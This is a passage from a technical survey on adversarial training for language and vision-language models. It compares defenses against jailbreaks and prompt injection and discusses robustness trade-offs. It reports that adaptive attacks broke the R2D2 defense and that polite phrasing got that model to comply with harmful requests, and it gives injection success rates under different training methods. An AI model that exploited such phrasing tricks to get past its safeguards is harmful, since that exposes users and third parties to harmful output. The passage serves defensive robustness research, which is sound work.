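Maksym Andriushchenko, Francesco Croce and Nicolas Flammarion later got past R2D2 almost every time with attacks adapted to each model. Xhonneux and colleagues then showed that it was also less helpful than standard knowledge tests had suggested, because those tests leave out the chat template, the fixed formatting that surrounds a user's message in normal use. With the template, R2D2 refused even "Tell me a story", but it answered the same request when the user asked politely. Polite wording also got it to comply with harmful requests. The training requests were mostly blunt commands, so the model had learned to react to their grammar, a shortcut similar to label leaking in FGSM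 training.

The case for training on embedding attacks is weaker for prompt injection, where the attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads. *SecPO* (2026) compared six versions of embedding-space training with ordinary preference training on a fixed set of text attacks, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. Injections succeeded 1.8% of the time after preference training and 2.2% to 7.0% of the time after embedding-space training. The low starting rate left little room to improve, but embedding-space training clearly didn't help. *SecPO*'s own method, which searches for new text attacks during training, made the model much harder to attack than preference training did.

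Other work changes how training uses the perturbations. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, give more weight to the harder adversarial examples in CAT and CAPO. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) trains only a small correction to the model's internal activations and leaves its weights unchanged. Applying the correction only at the last token left the model vulnerable to attacks that append text to the prompt.

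### Which findings carry over from image classifiers

Vision-language and language models also show a trade-off between clean and robust performance. It appears in the CLIP results above. Xhonneux and colleagues also found it when they trained seven versions of one language model: larger perturbation budgets in embedding space generally made the model more robust and lowered its MMLU score.

As with CIFAR-10 networks, adversarial images made for an ordinary vision-language model have little effect on a robust one. Images computed against LLaVA with the original CLIP encoder cut its captioning score to 3.1. With the FARE encoder, LLaVA scored 105.3 on the same images, about as high as on clean ones.

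Robust vision-language models also appear to rely on features people can see. At a perturbation size of 16/255, attacks on the adversarially tuned LLaVA models often made parts of the target sentence appear as visible text in the image. The gradient score of Wang, Luo and colleagues, described earlier, ranked chat models as well as classifiers.

The advice to train on non-targeted examples doesn't apply to language models. Sheshadri and colleagues found that training on non-targeted latent attacks protected about as well as training on targeted ones against some text attacks, and much worse against others. This is likely because the developer already knows which reply to prevent, so the target isn't random.

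It is mostly an assumption that the findings on attack steps apply to vision-language and language models. On CIFAR-10, training with fewer than seven steps often masks gradients, yet ΔCLIP used two to four. Both attacks in its classification tests rely on gradients, so a test with Square Attack, which does not, would be more convincing. Xhonneux and colleagues found that CAPO with one attack step gave about the same robustness as with ten. But CAPO training lasts only 360 updates, and in one of the CIFAR-10 runs described earlier, the first sign of catastrophic overfitting came after more than 3,700 updates. One-step training of language models may therefore avoid catastrophic overfitting only because it stops so early.
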